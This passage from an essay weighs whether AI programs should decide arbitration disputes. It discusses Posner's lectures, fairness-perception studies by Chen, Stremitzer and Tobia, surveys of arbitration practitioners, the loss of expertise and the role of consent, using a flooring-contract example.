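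This reply assumes that the provider will allow the audit and accept liability, but the provider has commercial reasons to do neither. Lawfare warns that judges who rely on language models to interpret legal texts give influence to private companies that may have incentives to manipulate the results. Arbitration is already private, so its users have accepted some of this risk. But a biased program could distort all the cases a provider handles, not just the few that a corrupt arbitrator can. Full automation therefore improves accountability only if someone can inspect the program and hold the provider liable. Without those conditions, a human arbitrator, even a badly placed one, at least gives the losing party somebody to question.

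### Departing from a rule

Eric Posner, the law professor who co-wrote the two studies, does not conclude from them that AI should replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply rules more strictly than judges do, and that nobody wants them on the bench. He regards judges' readiness to look beyond the rules as part of their job.

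Suppose the flooring contract stated that nothing the contractor did could waive the notice requirement. Suppose also that head office had moved without telling the owner. Read strictly, the contract gives the contractor $80,000. An arbitrator might think this unfair and look for a way to award $60,000.

The contractor could object that it had agreed its price on the basis of that clause. Commercial parties often want an arbitrator to apply the contract as written, and under the UNCITRAL Model Law arbitrators may decide by fairness instead of law only if the parties expressly authorise it. The law also has its own remedies for harsh results, such as the duty of good faith in many countries, and a program built to apply the law should apply these too. The war-crimes experiment suggests that an arbitrator who is free to depart from a rule may do so for bad reasons.

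Posner gave three reasons why AI is unlikely to replace judges. First, AI systems cannot reliably explain how they reached a decision. Second, human judges belong to a complex set of institutions that respond to one another and to public pressure. Third, AI learns from the "official story" in judicial opinions, which often differs from how judges actually decide. The first reason also applies to human judges, whose published reasons, by Posner's own account, may not be their real ones. The second has less force in arbitration, because arbitrators sit outside the court hierarchy and most awards are confidential.

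For close cases, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is a good reason for a human to decide a constitutional case, which affects everyone and which the public can debate. But nobody outside the flooring dispute will argue about its result, and the two companies might be just as content for a program to settle an evenly balanced case, provided neither could predict the result.

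### The feeling of being heard

Losing parties may find a decision easier to accept if someone listened to them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by the parties' chance to present evidence and reasoned argument. By that definition, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot adjudicate. The Nation (2026) similarly argues that robot judges compute instead of deliberating, so they cannot make people feel that someone has listened to their argument.

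In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans to rate the fairness of a decision procedure from 1 to 7. Participants read about a man who loses either an arbitration over a $2,500 camera, a request for bail, or a plea for a lighter sentence. A human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy to follow and reproduce or too complex to describe in simple terms.

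Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing and understandable reasoning each added about 0.3 points. A second study in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points and similar benefits from both features. An algorithm with a hearing and understandable reasoning was rated about as highly as a human with neither. Participants apparently saw some value in a hearing before a machine, even though it consisted of John speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

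The researchers also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The sense that the decision-maker understood John accounted for 12%, and his chance to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates rest on assumptions the researchers say they cannot verify. If the estimates are roughly right, people may come to accept AI decisions once they believe the AI is accurate, which is more likely now than in 2020.

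Participants gave arbitration low fairness ratings whether a human or an algorithm decided. Based on the published estimates, a human arbitrator scored about 3.6 and an algorithm about 3.2. Participants thought an algorithm passing a criminal sentence was fairer, at about 4.4, than a human deciding John's claim about the camera. The stories differed in too many ways to prove a general distrust of arbitration, which the study was not designed to measure. But the ratings suggest that adding a human will not by itself make consumers regard arbitration as fair.

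These participants were reading about somebody else's loss, and a person who has just lost $20,000 may react differently. The algorithm in the stories was also an older kind of system that could not discuss the case with John. The results do not test Fuller's argument, since a process can seem fair without being fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge this danger and give the examples of long hearings that never change the outcome and comforting but false explanations of a decision.

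A human signature could mislead in the same way, since even minimal review closed the overall fairness gap in the 2026 study by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. The National Center for State Courts (2023), an American non-profit, reports that both lawyers and non-lawyers tend to accept AI for gathering initial information, perhaps because they are used to search engines. Accepting this does not imply accepting an AI draft award, in which the program also chooses the winner.

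In a documents-only case, nobody speaks to the arbitrator anyway. The owner is heard if the arbitrator reads its emails and considers its argument. If the arbitrator signs the draft without doing so, the owner may feel better treated than if a program had decided alone, but only because it does not know that the arbitrator did neither.

### What arbitration users say

People who work in arbitration are growing used to AI, but the surveys are better evidence of their views on AI in general than on AI arbitrators. In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company, published a study of arbitration professionals. The association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that those who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who do not. The title implies that use creates trust, but people who trust AI are also more likely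 to use it. Both organisations sell AI services, and trusting AI with research is very different from letting it decide who wins.

The School of International Arbitration at Queen Mary University of London ran the other main survey, in 2025, with the law firm White & Case. Its respondents included in-house lawyers, arbitrators, lawyers in private practice, academics and companies that fund claims. JAMS, an American arbitration provider, cites the survey as showing that respondents expect AI use to grow significantly over the next five years. JAMS considers delegating decisions to AI a threat to the integrity of the procedure, and says many experienced practitioners are reluctant to rely on AI fully, particularly for complex legal reasoning.

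Many respondents in these surveys earn their living from arbitration, and some would lose work to an AI arbitrator. The in-house lawyers come closest to representing the companies that pay for arbitration. Neither survey targeted consumers or employees, whose cases automation might change the most.

Lawyers' behaviour may be more informative than their opinions. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reported in March that lawyers were excited about the American Arbitration Association's service but that many did not want to be the first to use it. That service keeps a human arbitrator, so the absence of a human cannot explain all of their reluctance. Another reason may be that a lawyer who recommends an untried procedure and loses has to explain the choice to the client.

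### The loss of human expertise

New arbitrators usually learn on small cases. If programs decided all of those, fewer people would have the experience to decide a $50 million dispute in 20 years, or to judge whether a program had decided a small one properly. This would extend to a whole profession the irony Bainbridge described, in which automation deprives people of the practice they need to supervise it and to do the harder work it leaves them. Developers would also have fewer new human awards to train and test their programs on.

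This loss of skill is easy to overstate, because many of the claims a cheap program would decide would never have reached an arbitrator and so would never have given anyone practice. Keeping an arbitrator to sign a program's drafts does little to preserve the skill. Arbitrators would preserve more of it by deciding some cases without a draft, and an institution could arrange that even if a program decided most of its cases alone.

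### Does consent change the balance?

Consent matters most when two companies of similar size and experience choose an AI decision-maker. When they sign the contract, neither knows which will later be the claimant, so both have a reason to want an accurate program. They can specify the program and its version, limit it to claims below a certain sum, and ask for test results. If they trade for years and have 20 small disputes, errors in one direction will partly cancel errors in the other. A company might rationally accept a slightly less accurate decision that costs a tenth as much. Their agreement answers much of the moral objection, though it may not make the award enforceable.

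Even these companies can only accept a risk they know about. If the provider publishes no error rates, a sophisticated company has to guess at the program's accuracy, just as a consumer does. Bargaining power can also be unequal between two companies. A flooring contractor that depends on one large customer for most of its work may sign whatever clause the customer proposes.

A consumer or employee usually finds the clause in a standard form and has no say in which program decides. The business chooses the program and may have thousands of cases from which to learn how it behaves. If models differ as much as the contract experiment suggests, a business could compare several and pick the one that suits it best, without anyone rigging the program. The consumer will probably use it only once. An employee's single case may concern a job or a discrimination claim, with no later cases to offset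 an error.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between "opting", which means facing an important choice and making it one's own, and "drifting", which means ending up somewhere through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. The paper is about careers and other life choices, but drifting also fairly describes how most people agree to arbitration when they open an account or start a job.

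Consent is weakest where automation would help most. Two large companies can freely agree to let a program decide their dispute, but they can also afford an arbitrator. A homeowner with a $900 claim needs a cheap decision more and has less power over the terms under which it is made.

The timing of consent can reduce this conflict. If both sides must agree after the dispute arises, as Lat proposes for minor court cases, the side that expects to lose will often refuse. The business could instead commit in the standard form to accept the program's decision, while the homeowner chooses once there is a dispute, or even after seeing the result. The business would then bear more of the risk of error, but it selected the program and is better able to demand that the provider improve it.
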